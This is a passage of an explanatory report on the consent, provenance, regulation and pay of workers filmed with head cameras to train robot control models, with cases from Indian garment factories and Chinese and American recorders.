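The law may not require unlearning anyway. The right to erasure covers only personal data, which a robot control model probably doesn't contain. Training done before the seamstress withdrew her consent also remains lawful, so the developer may keep the model but has to leave her footage out of the next one. A worker who never validly consented is in a stronger position, because the training was unlawful from the start and a regulator could order the model's deletion.

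Developers can instead limit each person's influence during training. Differential privacy does this by adding random noise, so that the finished model would be almost the same without any one person's data. The noise makes the model perform much worse. Google's VaultGemma (2025), a small language model trained this way, performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

### What a release should state

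A release is a form in which a worker permits particular uses of her recording. Because footage is hard to recall, most of her protection has to come from what she agrees to beforehand.

| Subject | What the release should state |
|---|---|
| Buyers | The name of each company that will get the footage, and how the collector will ask her about new ones |
| Duration | The last date on which the collector may sell the footage and a buyer may start training a new model on it |
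| Commercial use | Whether buyers may make money from the footage, including by selling robots that do her job |
| Model training | Whether buyers may train models on the video and on hand-pose data, and that existing models will remain in use if she withdraws |
| Resale | Whether buyers may pass the footage on, with a separate box for publishing it to anyone |
| Withdrawal | Whom to contact, the code for her clips, the deadline for deletion, and which copies the collector can't recall |

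The collector then has to choose a licence no wider than the release. If the seamstress agreed to two named buyers until 2029, the collector can't publish her clips under CC BY 4.0. It can sell them to those buyers under a contract that bans resale, ends in 2029 and requires the buyer to delete a worker's footage within, say, 30 days of a notice. The contract should also require the buyer to hold anyone it gives a copy to, such as a cloud contractor, to the same terms.

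Collectors could still publish open datasets under these terms, using the footage of everyone who ticks the box for publication. They would lose the footage of people who agree to robot training but not to unlimited public use, whose wishes an open licence currently ignores. Collectors may object to this loss, which is a real drawback because open datasets let universities and small companies compete with firms that hold a million hours privately.

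Someone who reads a long form at the start of a shift can also miss the important points. The six answers would fit on one page in the worker's own language, and the collector could read them aloud. For footage that is already public, a collector would have to go back to the people it filmed. Hub Labs could do this fairly easily because it pays its contributors directly. RoboCap-10k's collectors would have to go through employers in 11 countries, and some of the workers will have left.

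## Records of where footage came from

Provenance is the documented history of a recording, covering whom the collector filmed, where and on what terms, and what anyone has done to the recording since. A seamstress's release protects her only if someone can connect it to her clips. Once a collector has cut the recording of her shift into clips of about 18 seconds and mixed them with other people's, nobody can tell from the video whether she signed anything or who has bought the footage since.

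A robot developer needs a clip's history to find out whether it may train on the clip. A regulator needs it to learn who decided to film and why. The worker needs it to find her own clips and everyone who holds a copy. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a person who asks who received her data is normally entitled to the recipients' names, not just to categories such as "business customers". From May 2027, India's DPDP Act will give a similar right to people who consented. A collector that keeps no list of its sales can't comply with either rule.

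### A record for one hour of filming

Suppose a collector, Handwork Data, films a tailor at Blue Spool Knits, a factory in Tiruppur in south India. (Both companies are invented.) The table shows a complete record for one hour of footage, next to the version a buyer would get.

| Item | Full entry | What a buyer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Place and date | Line 3, Tiruppur, 16 November 2026, 10 to 11 am | India, November 2026 |
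| Employer | Blue Spool Knits, 420 employees | Garment factory with over 100 employees |
| Collector | Handwork Data, which planned the filming | The same |
| Wearer | Name and phone number, filed under a code | A code that differs for each buyer |
| Bystanders | Two colleagues, who signed the same release | Two bystanders, two releases |
| Release | Version 3, in Tamil, read aloud and signed on 12 November | Version, language, date and a blank copy |
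| Pay | 150 rupees on top of her wages, paid on 30 November | The same |
| Permitted uses | Training robot control models until the end of 2029, with no resale or publication | The same |
| Edits | 36 minutes cut, faces blurred with detector version 2, 55 clips kept | The same |
| Onward sales | Developers in Munich and Osaka, 1 December 2026 | Its own purchase |

The version number of the release form matters because collectors rewrite their forms. If Handwork Data adds a box in January for making footage public, the old form still applies to clips recorded in November. The version of the face detector is also useful because face-blurring software misses some faces. A collector that later gets a better detector can use the recorded version to find the clips it should process again.

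Keeping a record of where footage came from wouldn't take much work, because Article 30 of the GDPR already requires most controllers to document their purposes and the categories of people who receive the data.

### What published datasets disclose

Three more datasets are useful for comparison. *IndEgo* (2025) contains 197 hours of first-person video that 20 people recorded at an industrial research facility, in a project of Berlin's Fraunhofer IPK institute and four German universities. Reka, an AI company with a marketplace for people paid to record video, has published 7,834 hours of daily-life video as RekaDaily-10k. Humaid's *EgoViz-120* contains 120 hours of video of cleaning, cooking and laundry, filmed during ordinary shifts.

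| Dataset | Where | When | What the publisher states about consent | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HubEgo-100K | Removed | Date of each episode | Contributors agreed to AI and robotics training | No institutional review |
| RoboCap-10k | Share of hours per country | Not stated | Every wearer signed a form | Not stated |
| IndEgo | A research facility | Over several months | Written consent from wearers and people in the background | Approved by reviewing authorities |
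| Egocentric-10K | Not stated | Not stated | Nothing | Not stated |
| RekaDaily-10k | "Multiple regions" | Removed | Recorders opt in and must get other adults' agreement | Not stated |
| EgoViz-120 | One unnamed region | Not stated | Wearers agreed to recording and public release | Not stated |

Hub Labs published a datasheet, a document that answers a standard list of questions about a dataset. The list comes from *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, who took the idea from the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. They ask for the exact wording that people agreed to, but in Hub's datasheet Amirian and colleagues give a one-sentence summary of the agreement. Asked how much contributors were paid, they reply only that Hub compensates them. On ethical review, they explain that a company collected the data "and not as an institutional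 human-subjects study", then refer back to the contributors' agreement. Their answers on consent and ethical review therefore both depend on a one-sentence summary that no outsider has checked.

The datasheet still helps because it shows readers which answers lack detail. Hub Labs also asks everyone who downloads the data for a name, organisation, country and intended use, so it has a list of direct recipients.

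Hughes and colleagues describe a better procedure for RoboCap-10k, but they leave legal compliance to the partner in each country and never name the employers or sites. An outsider who doubts the consent forms therefore has nobody local to ask.

*IndEgo* gives the strongest account of consent. The researchers told participants that they intended to publish the footage, informed everyone who shared the workspace, and got written consent from people who appeared in the background. This is much easier with 20 people at a research facility than with thousands in factories. Still, a tailor sits beside the same neighbours every day, so a collector could get their signatures too.

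Build AI attaches nine pieces of information to each clip in Egocentric-10K. Only the factory number and the worker number concern the clip's origin. The rest are technical details such as frame rate and file size. The dataset card doesn't cover consent, country, employer, dates or pay. One version of the card gives a total of 2,138 workers, but a later one apparently dropped it, and Amirian and colleagues found no total in November 2026. Anyone can still find the total by counting the workers' folders, but because cards can change, a buyer should save a dated copy of any card it relies on.

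Build AI numbers the factories up to 85 in both its smaller and larger datasets. Its dataset cards don't show whether these are the same 85 factories, so a developer that trains on both can't tell whether it is using footage of some of the same workers twice.

Copies of a dataset can make its record worse. A buyer who found only Voxel51's *Egocentric 10K subset* could mistake its limits on use for Build AI's. The subset's card also contains the line "Here's a filled-out dataset card", which looks like leftover chatbot output.

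### Anonymity and outside checks

Before publishing its videos, Reka strips out the GPS coordinates, device identifiers and capture times. This protects recorders, some of whom film in their own homes. It also removes the facts that would let an outsider check where and when the filming happened. The conflict is general:

1. To check that a worker agreed, someone has to ask her, or at least see her signed release.
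2. To do that, the person checking needs her name or her employer's.
3. If everyone can get those details, so can people who might harm her, such as a future employer who wants to see how fast she sews.

The argument shows that the public can't do the checking without exposing the worker, but it doesn't rule out a check by one trusted party who sees the names and tells everyone else only the result.

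Employers have a weaker claim to secrecy than workers. The public learned about the cameras at Pearl Global because Scroll named the factory. In a plant with 420 employees, publishing the employer's name wouldn't tell a stranger whose hands are in a clip, and supervisors already know who wore the cameras. Naming a workshop of three people, however, would identify the worker. A collector could name only employers above a certain size, such as 100 people. Some factories would then refuse to take part, and a stranger with photographs of a factory's staff would find it easier to match them to the footage. For large sites, the benefit of letting journalists and unions ask questions probably outweighs both drawbacks.

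### Consent receipts with an auditor

A consent receipt is a dated copy of what a person agreed to. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group, published a standard format for one in 2018. An independent auditor could use such receipts in three steps:

1. The worker signs the release and keeps a copy. The auditor gets another, with her name and phone number.
2. The collector labels her clips with a code that only the auditor can match to a receipt.
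3. A buyer picks 100 clips at random and asks the auditor whether a release covers its planned use of each one. The auditor answers yes or no.

Medical trials have worked in a similar way for decades. A monitor visits the hospital and checks the signed consent forms, while the drug company receives the patients' data with codes in place of names. The monitor usually works for the drug company, but government inspectors can also check the forms. Nobody inspects collectors of egocentric data in that way yet.

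An auditor paid by the collector has a reason to be lenient. In August 2012 an Italian certification company certified working conditions at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, about three weeks before a fire there killed more than 250 people. Having buyers pay the auditor jointly would be safer. The auditor's list of names would also need strong protection, since a leak would undo the anonymity of the whole dataset.

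### Interviews with a sample of workers

Receipts can't show whether a supervisor pressed a worker to sign. Egolab's documents described its wearers as volunteers, and only the workers' accounts showed otherwise. The auditor therefore has to talk to some of the workers, preferably by phone and away from work.

A small sample of interviews is enough if the auditor spreads it across many factories. Suppose a dataset covers 85 factories, and managers at five of them misled everyone they filmed. An auditor who interviews six people in each of ten randomly chosen factories will miss all five bad factories about 53% of the time. If the auditor instead spreads those 60 interviews across 60 randomly chosen factories, the chance of missing all five falls to about 0.2%.

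Asking workers about the recording assumes that they answer honestly. Some will fear for their jobs, so a lack of complaints is weaker evidence than a complaint. If a worker can't describe what the footage is for, that is also useful evidence, even if she says she was happy to take part.

### Signed file histories

A buyer needs to know that the clip it receives is the one the release covers, which interviews and receipts don't establish. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe and Microsoft, publishes an open standard for this. A camera that supports it computes a digital fingerprint of the video, adds facts such as the time, and signs both with a secret key. Blurring a face changes the fingerprint, so the editing software signs a new entry that refers to the earlier one. If someone alters the file without signing, the signed fingerprint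 no longer matches it.

The standard also lets a company remove a detail, such as the location, while leaving a record of the removal. Reka could have used this to hide its recorders' addresses without erasing every sign that the information once existed.

A signature shows who made a statement, but not whether the statement is true. If Egolab had signed every Pearl Global clip as the work of a volunteer, the file history would have been valid whether or not the workers had volunteered. Anyone can strip the history from a file, so the history helps only buyers who refuse footage without it.

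### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a provenance record. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to have procedures that cover the origin of their training data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. Their technical documentation must also describe where the datasets came from. A developer using Egolab's footage would have to establish whether it was originally collected for an efficiency report or for robot training.

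Robots may never come under Article 10 directly. The Act originally applied its high-risk rules to AI that serves as a safety component in machinery, which includes robots. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery to a part of the Act where most of those rules don't apply directly, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, according to the explainer *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. These must cover the section of the Act that contains Article 10.

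The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. Until the Commission adds the AI requirements, manufacturers may rely on technical standards written for the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. Only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). For other regulated products, the AI Act's high-risk rules start on 2 August 2028.

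The digital rights network EDRi objects in *AI Omnibus deal* that machinery law may cover physical safety but wasn't designed for risks to fundamental rights. The objection also applies to footage, since an inspector checking whether a robot arm can crush a hand has little reason to ask whether a tailor in its training data agreed to be included. Many control models may escape the requirements anyway, because the amended AI Act doesn't automatically treat AI that only assists users or improves performance as a safety component if its failure would endanger nobody.

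Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. The Commission's guidelines mainly cover models that took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A control model that outputs only wrist and finger movements doesn't fit that description, but a large "world model" that generates video from text probably does, even if both were trained on the same clips. The Commission's template lets developers describe most privately purchased data in general terms, so a summary could cover a million hours of purchased factory footage in one line.

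### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain personal information, and when the data were collected. Memories.ai keeps its customers' names secret, but an AI laboratory that trained a public video generator on its footage should have to disclose the source under this law.

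The law defines generative AI as systems that produce synthetic content "such as text, images, video, and audio". Robot movements aren't on that list, and although "such as" leaves room for argument, a court would probably not count them. The law covers only systems available to the public in California, so it excludes a robot developer's internal model. It doesn't require a developer to state whether the people in the data consented.

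### Brands that buy from filmed factories

Clothing brands may come under a different kind of law, the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which requires very large companies to look for human rights abuses in their supply chains and deal with them. After amendments in early 2026, it covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in turnover, which must comply from July 2029. Inditex, which owns Zara and buys from Pearl Global, is far above both thresholds.

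The directive's annex lists arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy among the abuses that companies must look for, so filming tailors under a false explanation could count. If the tailors wore the cameras while sewing a brand's jackets, the brand would have a weak argument that selling the footage isn't part of making clothes. It would have a better argument that fire safety comes before head cameras, because the directive lets companies deal with the most severe and likely harms first.

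Brands could act before 2029. They already send auditors to their suppliers, and they know each factory's name and address, which buyers of footage often don't. These auditors could ask whether any outside company has filmed the workers and inspect the releases. But an annual visit would probably have missed the trial at Pearl Global, which lasted about two weeks. A brand would do better to require suppliers to tell it before any filming starts.

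## What recorded workers are paid and what they are owed

In the cases reported in 2026, workers received anything from a carton of mango drink to about $40 an hour for wearing the cameras. A brand's auditor who inspects the releases at a supplier could also ask what the workers there received.

### Pay for an hour on camera

At both Pearl factories, the workers' only compensation was a warm carton of Mango Frooti, according to The Wire. The free juice made workers at Pearl Global suspicious, Scroll found.

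A Guardian investigation in June 2026 reported that collectors paid Indian factories but workers got nothing extra. According to eWeek, it also found that factory owners resisted attempts to pay workers directly because they were worried about their margins. A direct payment from the collector would cost an owner nothing unless it reduced his fee or led workers to expect higher wages, so the owners probably regard the fee as theirs.

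People who can refuse the camera earn much more. The table converts their pay at about 95 rupees and 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

| Who wears the camera | Payment per hour | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Garment workers in a Chinese factory, on top of wages | 10 yuan | $1.50 |
| Vendors in the Bengaluru market, while minding their shops | 200 rupees, cut from 300 | $2.10 |
| Sriramyachandra, filming her chores in Chennai | 250 rupees | $2.60 |
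| Gao Bo, a Chinese mother who films chores six hours a day | 20 yuan | $3 |
| Recorders in the United States | $35 to $40 | $35 to $40 |

In the United States, Claru's job advert *Wearable Camera Data Contributor* (2026) lists pay of "$3540/hr", presumably meaning $35 to $40 an hour. *Entrepreneur* found American offers ranging from $10 to $150 an hour. Neither Hub Labs nor the companies behind RoboCap-10k have published what they pay.

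Advertised rates can also mislead. Staff of the Chinese app Mifeng Pai told reporters that recorders could earn 45 yuan an hour. When 易 tried the app, the basic rate was 20 yuan per accepted hour, and a recorder reached 45 only with the highest daily bonus. 易 filmed about half an hour of tasks such as wiping a table, had just over 20 minutes accepted, and earned less than 10 yuan. Renting the camera costs 19 yuan a day during promotions and about 39 otherwise. Without a bonus, a recorder needs nearly two accepted hours a day to cover the full rent.

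Staged studios pay for the whole shift, but the work is more monotonous. Instawork's advert for its Bengaluru kitchen offers 25,000 rupees a month, Kava reports. That is about 120 rupees an hour if the shifts last eight hours, six days a week. Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026) describes Rani N., an engineering graduate who records around 90 videos a day, each about four minutes long, at Objectways' studio in Karur. She spends about six hours a day folding towels and doing similar chores, and calls the job "tolerable".

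### What robot developers pay for the footage

The best available price comes from 易, who found that footage recorded without a robot sells in China for about 100 to 300 yuan ($15 to $45) an hour. Recordings of people steering real robots cost 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, and insidecm gives the same range in *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*. Scroll cites an estimate that laboratories will spend $1.5 billion to $50 billion on 100 million to 1 billion hours, which works out to $15 to $50 an hour. No collector has published a price list, so these figures are rough.

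At these prices, sellers would lose money if an hour of footage cost 500 to 700 yuan to prepare, as an unnamed expert said. The expert was probably describing footage made to order. According to EconoTimes, buyers of such footage may specify the lighting, background and particular movements, and may demand exclusive rights, so the collector can sell it only once.

Ordinary factory footage needs less preparation and can be sold to several customers. A collector that sells the same hour ten times at 100 yuan takes in 1,000 yuan, but the published prices don't show how often this happens. 易 warns against treating the gap between a worker's ten yuan and the sale price as profit. The hours workers record, the hours the platform approves and the hours the customer accepts are three different totals, and an order may pass through several subcontractors before reaching the person wearing the camera.

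### One hour of Shoba Kirubakaran's work

Shoba Kirubakaran earns $90 a month working six days a week from about nine to six, according to NPR. That is about 234 hours a month, or 38 cents an hour. NPR mentions no extra payment for wearing the camera.

Objectways can use only about half of its footage, and Yuan and colleagues kept about a tenth of theirs, so an hour of saleable footage takes more than an hour to film. The table compares her wages for that filming time with the Chinese sale prices, because nobody has reported what footage from Karur sells for.

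| | Half the footage is usable | A tenth is usable |
|---|---|---|
| Hours she must be filmed | 2 | 10 |
| Her wages for those hours | $0.77 | $3.85 |
| Share of a $15 sale price | 5% | 26% |
| Share of a $45 sale price | 2% | 9% |

Her employer pays those wages for packing aprons, so the collector gets the footage without paying even that much for her time. Based on the table, if the collector paid her a supplement equal to her wage for every hour on camera, each saleable hour would cost it 77 cents more when half the footage is usable. It could cover that even at the lowest sale price. If only a tenth is usable, the extra $3.85 would be a serious expense at a sale price of $15 but a modest one at $45.

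### Are the workers exploited?

Astha Kapoor told NPR that making workers record themselves without explanation is "exploitation of labor". In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. Exploitation can be harmful, leaving the person worse off than if the two had never dealt with each other, or mutually advantageous, when the person gains but on unfair terms.

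A deal can benefit both sides and still be unfair. In an English case from 1903, the *Port Caledonia* was dragging her anchor in a storm, and a tug's master offered to help for "£1,000 or no rope". The ship's master agreed, and he was better off paying than losing his ship, but the judge set the agreement aside and awarded the tug £200.

Deciding whether terms are unfair requires some idea of a fair price. Wertheimer uses the price that informed people would reach in a competitive market, where neither side can take advantage of the other's emergency or ignorance. Footage of working hands has something close to such a price in India. Instawork paid most of the vendors in Bengaluru 200 rupees an hour, on top of what their shops earned, to wear a camera while they did their ordinary work. Kirubakaran also wore a camera while doing her ordinary work, and her hourly wage was less than a fifth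 of that amount.

Kirubakaran gets nothing for being recorded mainly because the request comes through someone who can dismiss her. Her employer might say that the recording takes nothing from her, since she would have packed the aprons anyway. But the grocer in Bengaluru would also have sorted his stock anyway, and he was paid because he could say no. She doesn't appear to gain anything, and she bears the discomfort and the loss of privacy, so this is harmful exploitation. The same is true for the Pearl workers, even with their mango drink.

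The 200 rupees may be more than a fair market would pay her. The Bengaluru rate fell by a third within days, and it would probably fall further if millions of factory workers could offer their footage too. But it would have to fall a long way to reach zero, and the Chinese garment factory pays 10 yuan even though it could have paid nothing.

Sriramyachandra's case is different. "Who else will give you 250 rupees an hour just for doing housework?" she asked AFP, whose report Dawn published. Her rate is nearly three times what a tailor at Pearl Global earned per hour after the April pay rise. She is probably not exploited on Wertheimer's test, because the price looks competitive. Several collectors recruit in India, and a manager in the Chinese trade told 易 that it is easy to enter. It would be a weaker defence to say that the collector was free not to hire her and that she would then be poorer,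 since the tug's master could have said the same.

Ruth Sample's *Exploitation: What It Is and Why It's Wrong* (2003) holds that a person can exploit someone by profiting from an injustice she already suffers, even at the market price. On that view, the gap between Sriramyachandra's $2.60 and an American's $35 is a reason to suspect exploitation. Part of the gap exists because developers of household robots want recordings from American kitchens. Objectways told NPR that a robot used to steel plates might smash ceramic ones. Most of the gap, though, reflects how little an Indian housewife could earn from other work. That is a good reason to pay her more, but it applies equally to the workers who make shirts in Karur. The case against the factories is much stronger, because they pay nothing for recordings that other people nearby are paid to make.

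Companies can still treat paid recorders unfairly, as Instawork did when it cut the vendors' rate without warning. An app that advertises 45 yuan, mostly pays 20 and charges rent takes advantage of people who haven't yet worked out how much they will earn.

### The complaint about training a replacement

Kirubakaran would have a grievance about her pay even if no robot ever packed an apron. Paying recorders more would address that grievance, but not the complaint that robots will replace workers, since even a well-paid American recorder may be helping to put somebody out of work.

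Ponni, a 55-year-old who makes flower garlands on a Bengaluru roadside, accepted money to wear a phone on her forehead. She told AFP that the next generation doing work like hers "will face a problem". If she is right, most of the people who lose work will not have been paid for recordings, so any compensation should go to whoever loses work, filmed or not. Those who profit from the robots should pay it, because the harm comes from deploying the robots rather than from any one person's clips.

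Sellers of footage deny that there will be much harm. Ravi Shankar, head of Objectways, said robots should take over some jobs "so humans can go and do better things". Manish Agarwal of Humyn Labs, another Indian collector, suggested that a welder in India could one day manage a welding robot in Prague. Shankar also told NPR that his Indian clients want robots for work they can't find people to do, such as tapping rubber trees and dusting remote solar panels. These uses are plausible, but both men earn their living from the footage, and employers don't struggle to fill Kirubakaran's job packing aprons.

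### How soon could robots take the jobs?

Tests of Nvidia's GR00T 2 model, released on 9 November 2026, strengthened the evidence that first-person footage helps train robots. Average progress towards completing 72 tasks rose from 50% without the footage to 70% with all of it, 易 reports. Before the release, Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, had called the idea that such data could produce robots able to work anywhere "very unproven", in a Rest of World article that Scroll republished. The GR00T 2 results do not show that robots can cope with any workplace.

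易 points out that video also can't record touch: a seamstress feels whether the cloth is aligned and adjusts her grip, but a camera doesn't capture the force she uses. So a robot trained on thousands of hours of sewing video may still be unable to make a garment alone. Chintu Pal, a garment worker at Pearl Global, told The Wire he thought companies couldn't make such machines yet, because if they could, they would already have chased the poor away.

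The cost of robots may protect Indian workers for longer than skill does. Kapoor and Shankar told NPR that robots would be more expensive than people in India, where electricity is also costly and unreliable in places. NPR mentions a household robot that sells for $20,000, and Fortune (2026) reports that the Shanghai company Matrix Robotics charges about $99,000 for its humanoid. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, estimates that the cost of Chinese humanoids would have to fall by at least half before they were commercially viable.

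A factory that replaced Kirubakaran with the $20,000 robot would need 18 years to recover the price from her wages, even if the robot could do her job and its electricity were free. If the robot worked around the clock and replaced three packers, the factory would need about six years. If the robot also cost half as much, it would need three, which many factory owners would accept. Workers in Karur are therefore safe only while robots stay expensive or unreliable. An American warehouse that pays $20 an hour would recover $20,000 in about 25 weeks if the robot worked one shift a day, so robots are likely to replace people there first. Kirubakaran could then lose her job without a robot coming to Karur, if the brand had machines make and pack its aprons closer to its customers.

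Long-range forecasts are much less certain. Morgan Stanley expects more than a billion humanoids in use by 2050, mostly in industry and commerce. Matrix Robotics had received roughly 1,000 orders by June 2026.

### Hourly pay and wage supplements

Hourly pay suits freelancers because they don't have to wait for anyone to sell a robot before they are paid. Collectors should pay for all the time freelancers film, not just the time the software accepts, at least when the freelancers have followed the instructions. Otherwise freelancers lose money because of a blocked lens or a strict reviewer, although the collector could more easily spread that cost over many recordings.

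For employees, the equivalent is a supplement on top of wages. At the Bengaluru rate, a collector who films two hours for every hour it can sell would pay about $4.20 per saleable hour, between 9% and 28% of the sale price. If only a tenth of the footage were usable, it would pay $21 per saleable hour, more than the cheapest footage sells for. Collectors who pay properly would therefore have a strong reason to film less and choose better tasks, and workers would benefit from spending less time on camera.

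Under both arrangements, the worker gets nothing when the collector sells her clips again. The collector could pay her a fixed extra amount for each new customer. This requires only a list of sales, which the collector needs anyway to tell her who has her data.

### The trouble with royalties

A royalty would give recorded workers a share of later income, as songwriters have, but it might bring each worker little. Amirian and colleagues report that the first release of HubEgo-100K contains 10,124 hours of recordings, with the median contributor recording 21.3 minutes and the most active one 22.3 hours. If that release earned its contributors a million dollars, divided by time recorded, the median contributor would receive about $35 and the most active one about $2,200.

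| | Equal split among 12,227 people | Split by time |
|---|---|---|
| Median contributor | $82 | $35 |
| Most active contributor | $82 | $2,200 |

Splitting the money equally pays everyone the same regardless of how much they did, while splitting it by time pays a slow worker more than a skilled one for the same task. Paying people according to how useful their clips are for training the robot would be fairer, but a developer can't easily measure what one person's clips added to a model trained on thousands of people.

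The million-dollar figure is also generous, since it amounts to $99 per recorded hour, more than twice the top Chinese price. At $15 to $45 per recorded hour, a 10% royalty on sales would give the median contributor, who recorded 21 minutes, between 53 cents and $1.60. Transferring the money abroad could cost more than that. At Sriramyachandra's hourly rate, the same 21 minutes would earn about 93 cents, with no wait and no risk. Hub Labs gives the dataset away, so a royalty on sales would pay nothing.

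A royalty based on robots instead of footage would have to be divided among everyone whose recordings trained them. If a developer trained on 400,000 hours, HubEgo's contributors would have supplied about 2.5% of the total. For them to receive $1 million, the developer would have to set aside $40 million for everyone recorded. Royalties work for songs because a radio station knows which song it played, whereas a robot folding a shirt draws on all its training at once. Royalties make more sense for a master tailor whose filmed technique a company sells as a separate product.

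### Collective funds and retraining

Paying into a fund removes the need to calculate each worker's share, and the money can also help people who never wore a camera. American musicians won such a fund after a similar dispute. In August 1942 their union stopped its members from making records, which were replacing live bands. The record companies eventually agreed to pay a royalty on each record into a fund that hired musicians to play free concerts. It hired musicians who needed work, whether or not they had played on the records.

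Dockers on the American west coast made a comparable deal in 1960. They accepted new machinery in return for employers paying about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed pay. The fund covered only fully registered dockers, not casual ones, and a similar fund for Indian garment workers could easily leave out those hired through contractors.

A levy on footage sales alone couldn't finance much of this. India's textile industry directly employs about 45 million people, according to Scroll. If spending on footage reached $50 billion, the highest estimate, a 10% levy would raise $5 billion, or about $111 for each of them. That is little more than one month of Kirubakaran's pay. A 1% levy on humanoid robots would raise $50 billion if the market reached the $5 trillion that Morgan Stanley forecasts, but the countries that sell or use the robots would have to agree to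 share it with India.

Companies and governments promise retraining more often than anything else, and the evidence for it is mixed. A 2012 evaluation for the US Labor Department found that workers who had joined a programme for people displaced by imports earned less than similar workers four years later. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) compared applicants whose cases went to lenient or strict officials, and found that the programme raised earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, though the gains faded with time. Hyman's method is more convincing because chance largely decided who got the training.

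Amit Basole, an economist at Azim Premji University, told NPR he doubts that India has the "policy agility" to move displaced workers into new occupations. The country has 600 million people working or looking for work. Kirubakaran, who is 40, can't afford to study unpaid, so retraining would help her only if it replaced her wages and led to a job.
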